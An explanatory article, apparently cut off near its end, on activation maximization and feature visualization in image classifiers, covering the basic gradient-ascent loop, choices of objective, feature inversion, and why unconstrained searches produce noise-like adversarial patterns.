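# Feature visualization by activation maximization in image models

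## What is activation maximization, and how does the basic procedure work?

Activation maximization is a technique for studying trained neural networks. A researcher picks a quantity inside the network, such as the output of one artificial neuron, and searches for an input that makes it as large as possible. When the network takes images, the search produces an image that researchers hope shows what that part of the network responds to. Feature visualization is the broader term for making such images, though some authors use the two terms interchangeably.

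Training sets millions of numbers inside an image network, and beyond the first layer a person can learn very little from reading them. The pictures produced by activation maximization are easier to read, but they are also easy to misread because some of what appears in them comes from the network and some from the search that produced them. Much of the research since 2009 has gone into making the pictures look sensible, which doesn't necessarily make them faithful to the network.

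### Images, neurons and channels

A digital colour image is an array of numbers, three for each pixel, which give its red, green and blue values. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high therefore consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point x in a space with 150,528 dimensions, so changing the image means moving the point.

That is the input size of GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, the network behind many of the best-known pictures in this field. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described the 22-layer network in *Going deeper with convolutions* and won that year's ImageNet classification contest with it. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*,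 but the contest used only 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs, each with one label. People who say they trained a network "on ImageNet" usually mean the 2012 edition of this smaller set. Its categories include 118 dog breeds, according to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), which may help explain why dogs turn up in some synthetic pictures.

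GoogLeNet processes an image in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The basic element is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the same set of weights, called a filter, applies at every position. All the neurons that share a filter form a channel. One middle layer of GoogLeNet has an output of size 14 × 14 × 512, which means 512 channels, each a grid of 14 × 14 neurons, or 100,352 neurons in total. Between some of the layers, pooling operations shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so neurons in later layers depend on larger parts of the image. The last layer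 with weights produces 1,000 raw scores called logits, one for each class, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1.

One can visualize a neuron, a channel, a class output or a combination of these. In a layer with 512 channels, the activations at one grid position form a list of 512 numbers, which is a point in what *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) calls activation space. Each channel is one axis of this space. A direction can also combine channels, such as equal parts of two, and one can search for an image whose activations extend far in that direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active components at a time. Each component corresponds to a direction in activation space. Researchers call these directions features and visualize them like any other unit.

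### The loop

The search uses the gradient of a unit's activation a(x) with respect to the image x. This gradient, ∇a(x), is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each number in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the activation would change if only that number in the image increased slightly. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the entries in a single pass backward through the network, from the unit to the pixels.

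Training uses the same algorithm to compute a different derivative. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, give both update rules, and the comparison is instructive. In training, each weight w changes according to

w ← w − η ∂C/∂w

where C is the network's error on labelled photographs and η is a small step size. The photographs stay as they are, and the weights move in the direction that lowers the error. Activation maximization does the reverse:

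x ← x + η ∇a(x)

Activation maximization keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image by gradient ascent to increase a chosen activation. It uses no labels and does not require a photograph.

The whole procedure is then short enough to write out.

1. Fill the image with random values.
2. Run the image through the network and record a(x). This is the forward pass.
3. Run backpropagation to obtain ∇a(x), with the weights fixed.
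4. Replace x by x + η∇a(x).
5. If the search has a limit on the length of x, rescale x to meet it.
6. Return to step 2, unless the activation has stopped rising, has passed a chosen level, or the allotted number of steps has run out.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They drew each starting pixel at random between 0 and 1. After every step, they rescaled the image so that its length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, matched the average for their dataset. Forcing the pixels of their digit images to stay between 0 and 1 made the results worse, so they let the values go outside the range of any real image. Later work used more computation. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for most of their pictures, with a step size of 0.05 and the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step separately for each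 number it changes.

### A unit with two weights

A simple example is an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a unit that computes the weighted sum a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The gradient is (3, 4) for every image, so without a limit the search can increase the activation forever. The image (3, 4) gives an activation of 25 and (30, 40) gives 250, but the two differ only in contrast. With a limit on the length of the image vector, the search finds the pattern that activates the unit most at a given strength.

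Suppose the image's length can be at most 1. The image (1, 0), which uses only the first pixel, gives an activation of 3. Using only the second pixel gives 4, and an even split, about (0.71, 0.71), gives 4.95. The best choice is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This is the maximum because a weighted sum never exceeds the length of the weights times the length of the image (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and the weights have length √(3² + 4²) = 5. The activation reaches 5 only when the image has length 1 and points the same way as the weights. The loop approaches this maximum quickly. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1 and rescaling to length 1 after each step, the activation rises from 3 to 4.04, then 4.56, then 4.80, and continues toward 5.

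A penalty on the image's length can replace the limit. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximized a class's logit minus λ times the squared length of the image, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-pixel case, the maximum is then at (3, 4)/(2λ), which is again (0.6, 0.8) when λ = 2.5.

Erhan and colleagues pointed out that for any unit in a network's first layer, the image that maximizes activation is a scaled copy of the unit's weights, if activation means the weighted sum before any further function is applied. The image therefore shows the unit's filter, often an edge or a stroke, and the search sets only the overall contrast.

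For deeper units, the gradient changes as the image changes. Near any given image, one can still approximate the activation by a weighted sum, which Simonyan and colleagues write out using the entries of the gradient at that image as the weights. Each pass of the loop therefore treats the network as if it were the two-pixel unit, with ∇a(x) in place of (3, 4). The approximation holds only near that image, because once the image has moved, some neurons that were at zero have switched on and others have switched off, which changes the gradient. The steps therefore have to be small, and the loop has to recompute the gradient at each one.

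Neurons that switch on and off can also give the activation many peaks. Take a single pixel x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, one active when x is positive, with output max(0, x), and one active when x is negative, with output max(0, −x). Let a unit in the next layer add the first output to twice the second. If the search starts at x = 0.3, it follows the gradient up to x = 1, where the unit's activation is 1. The activation is 2 at x = −1, but to get there the search would first have to lower the activation. The end point x = 1 is a local maximum, because the activation there is higher than at any nearby point but lower than at x = −1. A deep network contains many such switches, and in general there is no guarantee that the loop has found the highest peak.

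The practical importance of this is less clear than the mathematics suggests. Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts for units in the third layer of small networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and on patches of natural images of 12 × 12 pixels. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the unit they came from. The starts no longer agreed on patches of 20 × 20 pixels, and the researchers suspected that the earlier agreement had depended on the simplicity of the data. Yet *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of later work on much larger images, reports that different random starts often still end in similar pictures. The two findings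 are compatible, because a unit's activation can have thousands of local maxima whose images look alike to a person. Agreement between random starts is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds to only one kind of image.

### Where the method came from

Activation maximization resembles a much older idea in neuroscience, where an image that makes a cell fire strongly is called the cell's preferred stimulus. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 1950s experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its primary visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges in certain orientations. Hubel and Wiesel had to test images one after another, but researchers with a trained network have all of its weights and can calculate which change to the image will raise the response.

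Erhan and colleagues turned that calculation into a general method in 2009, for networks trained without labels. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied it to a classifier trained on ImageNet, and as far as they knew, they were the first to do so. Classifiers are convenient for this because each output neuron corresponds to a named class, so one knows in advance what the picture should contain. Simonyan and colleagues started with an image of zeros instead of random values and added the average training image to the result.

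The method reached the general public in June 2015 through *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog. The post described how to start from random noise and adjust it towards "banana", and noted that this works poorly unless the image is also required to share some statistics with natural images. The pictures that became famous were made by starting from a photograph instead of noise and amplifying everything that a whole layer already responded to, rather than a single unit. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first step makes it a little more birdlike, the layer's response grows, and the next step pushes further in the same direction. Animals appeared throughout the results, which Mordvintsev and colleagues attributed to a training set made up mostly of animal pictures. Two weeks later they released their code in *DeepDream* (2015), and the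 technique became known by that name. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The building blocks of interpretability*, announced a successor, the software library Lucid, which made it easy for others to visualize individual units.

### Why not just look through photographs?

An alternative to activation maximization is to run a large set of real photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. Nguyen and colleagues list several drawbacks. The search takes a lot of computation when there are many units, and the collection may not contain the most informative image. If the top photograph shows a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch, and someone still has to work out what the top photographs have in common. An image optimized from noise should in principle avoid the ambiguity, because optimization favors only changes that raise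 the activation. Olah and colleagues' main argument for optimization is that it separates what causes a response from what merely tends to accompany the cause. Whether it does so reliably needs testing against real images. When Mordvintsev and colleagues synthesized images for "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network might never have had a training picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Photographs of weightlifters alone could not have shown whether the arm affected the network's score, but the optimization started without an arm and added one, which suggests that it did.

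## Which quantity should the image maximize?

The loop works for any number that is computable from the network's activations and differentiable with respect to the image. The choice of this number, called the objective, determines what the image shows about the network. Some objectives also produce artifacts that a viewer could easily mistake for something the network has learned.

In the formulas below, h[i, j, k] is the activation at row i and column j of a layer's grid, in channel k.

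### One neuron or a whole channel

The narrowest objective is the activation of one neuron at one position:

a(x) = h[i, j, k]

This neuron depends only on a square patch of the image, its receptive field. The gradient is zero at every pixel outside the patch, so the search never changes those pixels. The patch grows with depth. In AlexNet, a 2012 ImageNet classifier with an input 227 pixels wide, the receptive field is 11 pixels wide in the first convolutional layer, 51 in the second, 99 in the third and 163 in the fifth (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*). Maximizing a neuron in the third layer therefore changes about a fifth of the image and leaves the starting noise everywhere else, unless a regularizer removes it. The visible pattern can be even smaller. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph from a small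 block of neurons, the region that affected those neurons was sometimes much smaller than their theoretical receptive field.

A channel objective adds up the output of one filter over all positions:

a(x) = Σᵢⱼ h[i, j, k]

The gradient of this sum is the sum of the single neurons' gradients. Every position applies the same weights, so a pattern that excites the filter in one place also excites it in another, and the search puts copies of the pattern all over the image. Lucent's *Native Objectives*, the guide to a feature visualization library for PyTorch, likewise explains that because the filter is shared, a channel objective should repeat the feature many times and a neuron objective should produce it once. Since the tiling comes from the objective, an image full of eyes doesn't show that the network has learned to detect crowds of eyes. A channel that responds to a single eye would also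 produce such an image.

The copies also interfere with each other. Neighbouring neurons in AlexNet's third convolutional layer have receptive fields 99 pixels wide but only 16 pixels apart, so most pixels belong to many fields. The best image for the whole channel is therefore a compromise and may not be the best for any single neuron. The neuron objective is better for showing an isolated pattern. For this objective, Lucent defaults to the neuron at the centre of the grid, or the bottom right of the four central neurons when the grid has an even number of rows and columns. Channel objectives are still more common. They are Lucent's default and produced most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*.

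Some authors take the mean over positions instead of the sum. On a grid of 14 × 14 positions, the sum is 196 times the mean. Without a penalty, the same images maximize both, but a penalty of fixed strength weighs 196 times more heavily against the mean. The effect of a fixed penalty also varies between networks, because their neurons have very different output ranges. Mahendran and Vedaldi dealt with this by dividing each unit's activation by the largest value it reached on ImageNet's validation photographs, and by the square of its receptive field's width.

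A neuron that is switched off usually stays off after a small change to the image, so its gradient is zero and the search cannot start from that image. The Lucid tutorial defines its channel objectives on the weighted sums before the network replaces negative values with zero. These sums still have a nonzero gradient when the neuron is off.

### A whole layer

DeepDream's objective singles out no unit. It adds up the squares of all the activations in a layer:

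a(x) = Σᵢⱼₖ h[i, j, k]²

Squaring the activations makes each neuron influence the image in proportion to its current activation, because the derivative of h² is 2h times the derivative of h. If one neuron is at 3 and another at 1, the first has three times the weight of the second, and a neuron at zero has none. As a result, whatever the layer already responds to grows fastest. In the code that Mordvintsev and colleagues released, which Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* reproduces, one line implements this by setting the gradient at the chosen layer equal to the activations, and the program then runs backpropagation from there. The notebook describes the objective as the length of the activation vector (its L2 norm), not the squared length. The result is the same because both gradients point the same way and the code rescales every step to a standard size.

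Some DeepDream implementations don't square the activations. *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016), written for the Keras library, squares them and divides by the size of the layer, but the TensorFlow tutorial maximizes their plain average. A plain average gives equal weight to the neurons with activations of 3 and 1, so the photograph's existing content has less influence on what appears.

Mahendran and Vedaldi studied a close relative that they call caricaturization. They recorded a photograph's activations once, set any negative ones to zero, and used the result as fixed weights:

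a(x) = Σᵢⱼₖ w[i, j, k] · h[i, j, k], where w[i, j, k] = max(0, h[i, j, k]) for the original photograph

The search starts from the same photograph. For a layer without negative activations, its first step points in the same direction as DeepDream's. Later steps differ because DeepDream's weights change with the image and can amplify things that were barely present at the start, while the caricature's weights always come from the original photograph. With a photograph of a red fox and a network called VGG-M, caricatures from the first layers only had stronger colours. Those from the second convolutional layer exaggerated long straight structures, those from the fourth exaggerated round ones, and those from the fifth exaggerated the fox's head. Caricatures from the last layers had several fox heads in the background.

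Maximizing a layer objective shows what the layer responds to in a particular photograph. It reveals little about what any one unit does, because the resulting image mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons.

### A class: logit or probability?

For a class c, one can maximize either the logit S_c or the probability that the softmax function computes from all the logits:

a(x) = S_c(x)  or  a(x) = p_c(x) = exp(S_c) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

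The class neurons receive input from the whole image, so neither objective constrains the position or number of objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi maximized logits such as "tree frog", "goose" and "cheeseburger" in three networks. They could easily recognize parts of the object or several instances of it in the resulting images, but the images were fragmented and scrambled. They took this as a sign that the networks tolerate large changes in pose and heavy occlusion. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the search might be the cause, because when each pixel changes separately, it is easier to add another fragment than to assemble one coherent object.

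Maximizing a class's logit has tended to give better pictures than maximizing its probability, although probability looks like the more natural objective because it is the classifier's final output. Simonyan and colleagues tried both and found the probability images "not visually prominent", and *Feature Visualization* also reports better visual quality with logits. The usual explanation is that a probability can rise without any new evidence for the class.

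A classifier with three classes might output logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first class has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67. The table shows how this probability changes with the logits.

| Change | Logits | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| Raise the first class by 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 |
| Lower both rivals by 1 | 2, 0, −1 | 0.84 |
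| Lower the first class by 1 and both rivals by 3 | 1, −2, −3 | 0.94 |
| Raise all three by 10 | 12, 11, 10 | 0.67 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Lowering the other two logits by 1 therefore changes the probability of the first class as much as raising its own logit by 1, although the image contains no more evidence for that class. The probability can reach 0.94 while the evidence for the class goes down. ImageNet has 999 other classes for each class, many of them dog breeds, and an image that lowers the logits of all the dogs can make "volcano" more probable without looking like a volcano.

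The last row shows a weakness of logits. All three scores have gone up by 10, which is a large gain for a search that maximizes the first logit, but the classifier is no more certain than before. Something similar happens in practice. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimized for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit too, since the two antelopes look alike, and the target may not end up as the most active unit in its layer. They argue for maximizing the softmax or its logarithm, which favours images that excite the target and not its neighbours. One can also apply the softmax across a hidden layer.

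It is also possible that the softmax is simply hard to optimize through, a hypothesis that *Feature Visualization* sets beside the usual explanation. The formulas show one way this could happen. The gradient of the logarithm of the probability is

∇ log p_c = (1 − p_c) ∇S_c − Σ pⱼ ∇Sⱼ, where the sum runs over the rivals j

and the gradient of the probability itself is p_c times this. If all 1,000 classes are equally probable at the start, p_c is 0.001 and the gradient shrinks a thousandfold. Research on adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a classifier fail, has run into similar trouble with the softmax. The remedy there is to work with the logits and a term called LogSumExp:

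log p_c = S_c − log Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

The log probability has the same maxima as the probability, but its gradient lacks the factor p_c. For the three logits above, it is 2 − 2.41 = −0.41, the logarithm of 0.67. Olah and colleagues tried maximizing it, but it didn't seem better than using the raw probabilities.

That result fits the usual explanation, because the logarithm leaves the rival classes in the gradient. Their weights pⱼ add up to 1 − p_c, which is also the weight on the target class, so half of the total weight always goes to pushing rivals down. But the result is weak evidence against the other explanation, because Adam's step adjustments would hide much of a uniform shrinkage of the gradient with or without the logarithm. Neither Olah and colleagues nor Simonyan and colleagues gave measurements. It seems that logits have worked better for searches with weak regularizers and that nobody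 has properly established why.

The dispute matters less when something else keeps the image realistic. According to *Feature Visualization*, very strong regularization with a generative model fixes the problem, and the probability can then be a principled objective. A search that can only produce plausible photographs has fewer ways to lower the scores of the 999 other classes without showing the object. Researchers can then maximize the logit to see what adds to a class's score, or the probability to see what sets the class apart from the others.

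### Minimizing an activation

Reversing the sign of the step, x ← x − η∇a(x), produces an image that lowers the activation as far as possible, which shows what suppresses the unit. This only makes sense for the weighted sum before negative values become zero, since the final activation can't go below zero.

For the two-pixel unit from the previous section, 3x₁ + 4x₂, the minimum at length 1 is (−0.6, −0.8), the exact negative of the maximum. Deeper units have no such symmetry. *7.1 Learned Features*, by tootouch, gives the example of unit 484 in one of GoogLeNet's middle layers. Maximizing it produces wheels, and minimizing it produces something that appears to have eyes. Negative weighted sums all become zero, so the next layer receives the same input whether the sum is −1 or −50. The rest of the network therefore receives no information about most of the range between the two pictures.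 The picture of eyes is informative only about combinations. It suggests that eyes beside a wheel would reduce the unit's response to the wheel, which one could test on real photographs. Logits are different, because the softmax uses their negative values too.

### Matching a photograph

Feature inversion replaces "as large as possible" with "the same as in this photograph". Let Φ(x) be the list of all activations in a layer and x₀ a photograph. The objective is then

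a(x) = −‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The highest possible value is zero, which the search reaches when the two lists are identical. A neuron at 3 in the photograph should also be at 3 in the new image, so overshooting counts as an error, and neurons at zero should stay there. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started this search from random noise, so that everything specific to the photograph had to come from the activations. Their question was how much information about an image a layer keeps. This is different from asking what a unit responds to, and a layer may keep plenty of detail that none of its units represents in a recognizable way.

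Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 validation photographs. Inverting the first few layers gave almost the original image, and the other convolutional layers gave faithful but increasingly blurry versions. The next layers, with 4,096 neurons each, gave arrangements of parts similar but not identical to the original's. Even the 1,000 logits preserved some of these elements. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the inversion and could recover colours and rough contours from the class probabilities alone. Mahendran and Vedaldi caution that a network trained this way may produce an average of all the images that fit the representation, which hides how much those images differ.

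Running the search from several random starts shows what a layer discards. Reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late layer of the network VGG-VD had several copies of the bird or its parts in different places and sizes, and a monkey's eye was about 20% too large. To check whether the search had simply failed in a different way each time, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 24 starts for each of 24 photographs in AlexNet. Except under the strongest regularization, the errors were nearly the same for every start (a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less), so the different pictures were nearly equivalent at that layer.

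The reconstructions match activations, which makes them look more trustworthy than they are. In the 2014 experiments, the average error for AlexNet's logits was 8.5% with the strong smoothness penalty that Mahendran and Vedaldi preferred for late layers. On this scale, 100% is the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. Making the penalty a hundred times weaker reduced the error to 5.3%. In a later test, 13 people compared reconstructions and generally found the regularized ones easier to understand, with a strong penalty working best for very deep layers. The pictures people found clearest therefore matched the activations less closely than some others did. With a much weaker penalty, the match remained very accurate, but the images barely resembled anything natural.

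## Why does unconstrained maximization produce noise?

Without constraints, maximizing a unit in a large network usually produces something like coloured static. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows a search that starts from random pixels and maximizes the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but a person can't recognize anything in it. The colours are unnatural and the brightness changes from one pixel to the next, which researchers call a high-frequency pattern. *Feature Visualization* reports the same problem and found that carefully tuning the step size doesn't solve it. A long search tends to bring out some of what the neuron detects, but noise still dominates.

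If the same loop starts from a photograph, a change too small to notice can change the network's answer. In one example from the survey, a network labelled a slightly altered picture of a school bus "ostrich". Such an image is called an adversarial example. The two searches differ only in their starting point, so research on adversarial examples is also the main source of evidence about the noise.

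### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If every input with a positive weight increases by a small amount ε and every input with a negative weight decreases by ε, each change raises the sum. The total increase is ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

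GoogLeNet's input has n = 150,528 numbers. If each weight has size 0.01 and each input moves by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, the unit's output rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the directions are random, most of the increases and decreases cancel, and the typical change is only

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The favourable pattern has 388 times the effect of the random one, yet both consist of equally small steps. If the signs of the weights are irregular, the two patterns also look alike, and a person would call both noise.

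Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph with steps of about this size. They also tested a classifier without hidden layers that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. The pattern of changes had no visible connection to either digit, although in such a simple classifier the pattern is exactly the signs of the weights. This experiment may have used much larger steps because the changes had only 784 pixels to add up over, but Goodfellow and colleagues didn't report the smallest step that would have worked.

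The linear explanation has been challenged because deep networks are not weighted sums. A single weighted sum holds only within a region of images where no neuron switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether a photograph and its adversarial version lie in the same region, as the linear explanation assumes. They didn't, and the adversarial direction crossed significantly more regions than a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out a single linear region, but small effects can still add up across many regions if the gradient changes only a little from one to the next. Counting the regions doesn't measure how much the gradient changes.

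A bigger gap in this explanation is that the arithmetic is the same however the signs of the weights are arranged. If a unit's weights formed a smooth picture of a pepper, the most effective small change would be a faint pepper. The sum explains why imperceptible changes are enough, but something else must make the most effective pattern so irregular.

### Strides and pooling print a grid on the gradient

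Part of the irregularity comes from the way convolutional networks shrink an image. Many layers have a stride of 2, meaning they apply their filters only at every second position. A filter three inputs wide then covers inputs 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so inputs 3 and 5 are each covered twice, but inputs 2, 4 and 6 only once.

Backpropagation adds up one contribution to an input's gradient for every filter position that covers it. If all the weights and all the gradients arriving from above are 1, the gradient along a row is 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 away from the edges. In two dimensions the counts for rows and columns multiply:

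```
4  2  4  2  4
2  1  2  1  2
4  2  4  2  4
2  1  2  1  2
```

A single step of gradient ascent would produce this grid on a plain grey image. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes the same pattern in networks that generate images, many of which enlarge images with the same operation as the backward pass through a convolution. The filter covers some inputs more often than others whenever its width isn't divisible by the stride. A filter of width 4 with stride 2 covers every input twice in each direction. With width 7, the counts are 3 and 4 in each direction, which become 9, 12 and 16 in two dimensions. The relative difference between counts shrinks as filters get wider, so the grid becomes fainter. Several such layers in a row can produce grids at several scales.

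Max pooling adds a less regular pattern. During backpropagation, only the position that held the largest value in its neighbourhood receives any gradient. That position varies between neighbourhoods, so the gradient is scattered. Odena and colleagues believe that max pooling causes the disorderly part of the noise in DeepDream images.

One experiment tested the grid's effect by running DeepDream once with the image in a fixed position and once with a different shift at every step. The fixed version had severe artifacts and the shifted version had fewer, which is consistent with the grid's contributions partly cancelling when it falls on different pixels. In another experiment from the same study, an image generator learned from the gradients of a second network that evaluated its output. The generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels when the second network's first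 layer had a stride of 2, but only a very mild pattern when that layer was an ordinary convolution.

In these cases, the gradient correctly shows that the network's output depends more on some pixels than on their neighbours. But this difference comes from the filter width and stride that the designers chose, so a grid in a picture is not evidence of what the network has learned. *Feature Visualization* calls strides and pooling an important part of the cause and says that the rest is not fully understood. A search can also find high-confidence static without using a gradient, which is one reason to look for other causes.

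### Training covers only natural images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran such a search with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class. In each round it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs it through the classifier. If the changed image scores higher for any class than that class's current best, it replaces that image. The algorithm needs only the classifier's output, so strides and pooling can't affect the search through the gradient.

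"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" tried two ways of describing an image. In one, each pixel started at a random value and changed independently. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The classifiers were LeNet, with an error rate of 0.94% on handwritten digits, and AlexNet.

| Classifier | Description of the image | Generations | Median confidence |
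|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Independent pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Pattern-generating network | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Independent pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Pattern-generating network | 5,000 | 88.11% |

People couldn't recognize the intended class in these "fooling images". Although the median confidence for AlexNet with independent pixels was low, evolution found static for 45 classes that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the gradient ascent of Simonyan and colleagues, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, and reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognizable images. Adding a regularizer made the images more recognizable but slightly lowered the confidence.

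One hypothesis is that a classifier learns only to separate classes. It estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, but not p(x), the probability of the image itself. The boundaries between classes divide the whole space of possible images, most of which are not photographs, so even an image of static falls in some class's region. A point deep inside that region can receive high confidence even if it is far from any training example. Training doesn't prevent this because the training set contains no images of static, so the classifier is never penalized for labeling one a lion.

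One remedy is to add static and other fooling images to the training set under their own label. This failed with LeNet, where evolved images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining on new fooling images, which by then made up 25% of the training set. With AlexNet, median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after one round. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the same kind of pattern-generating network into the fooling class, so it had largely learned to detect pictures made by that kind of network. Both results fit the hypothesis, since a few thousand examples can cover only a small part of the space.

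The hypothesis doesn't explain why different networks respond to the same unnatural images. If training leaves a network's responses to such images arbitrary, two networks that start from different random weights should usually disagree about them. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterned images for one ImageNet network and tested them on another with the same architecture. The two networks agreed on the top class for 64.4% of the images on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Both gave at least 99% confidence for only 6.1%. Agreement was lower between different architectures. AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet on 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet.

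Some of this agreement probably comes from features that people can see once they know the class. The image for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "starfish" is orange and blue. In many images, removing some copies of a repeated element slightly lowered the confidence, so the copies contributed to it. These images were not arbitrary, though they don't look like photographs. It is harder to establish whether static is also not arbitrary, because a person can't recognize anything in it.

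### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that much of what looks like noise is useful information. A classifier trained for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it.

A pattern can predict an image's class even when it is too faint to see. Suppose there are two classes of images, and each image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. In class A, an irregular pattern raises half of the pixels by 0.002 and lowers the others by 0.002. In class B, the pattern is reversed. Each pixel also varies independently at random by about 0.1, which hides the pattern. A unit can still detect it by adding the pixels that are raised in class A and subtracting the others. The pattern contributes 10,000 × 0.002 = 20 to the total for class A and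 −20 for class B, while the random variation contributes about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 in either direction. The sign of the total gives the right class about 98% of the time.

Very small pixel changes can also fool the unit. Moving every pixel by 1/255 against the pattern lowers the sum by 39, which takes an average class A image from 20 to −19. Maximizing the unit from a plain grey image turns every pixel pure black or pure white and raises the sum by 5,000. The result looks like static, but it accurately shows the pattern the unit uses, at 250 times its natural strength.

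Ilyas and colleagues define such patterns formally. A feature f is any function that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With the labels written as y = 1 and y = −1, f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

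The unit in the example is useful but not robust, because its worst-case average is negative.

Their main experiment tests whether real photographs contain features of this kind. They chose a new class for each photograph in a training set, for instance "cat" for a picture of a dog. They then altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", and stored it with that label. The resulting training set looks almost entirely mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified the original, unaltered test photographs with good accuracy. If the small changes had exploited only accidents in the first network's weights, the second network would have learned nothing from them that applies to real cats.

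A second experiment used feature inversion, described in the previous section. For each training photograph, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it to match the photograph's activations in the layer before the logits. With an ordinary network, the resulting images tended to look like the unrelated pictures. A new network trained on these images was accurate on ordinary test photographs but had almost no resistance to adversarial changes. Matching the activations had thus added enough information to classify real photographs while leaving the visible content mostly unchanged.

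These experiments show that invisible predictive features exist, but not that all adversarial changes consist of them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Nakkiran's adversarial examples, from which a new network can't learn anything that applies to other images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their interpretation and extends the question to networks that learn without labels. The experiments also concern small changes to photographs, while activation maximization produces strong static from noise. The made-up unit shows how the same feature could account for both, but a real search may also find responses that no photograph would cause.

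### Networks trained to resist small changes

The strongest evidence about the noise comes from changing the network and leaving the search alone. Adversarial training replaces the usual training objective with

minimize over the weights: average of max over δ of C(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where C is the classification error. For each photograph x with label y, a short search finds the change δ that raises the error most, and the weights then adjust to classify the changed photograph correctly. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used seven search steps and a maximum length of ε = 3. Spread evenly over 150,528 numbers, that is about two brightness steps each.

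They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, in this way and compared it with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. For both, they maximized single components of the layer before the logits by plain gradient ascent, with no penalty or random transformations, starting from noise or random photographs. Their code limited the total change to a length of 1,000, but this had no effect because two images with values between 0 and 1 are at most 388 apart.

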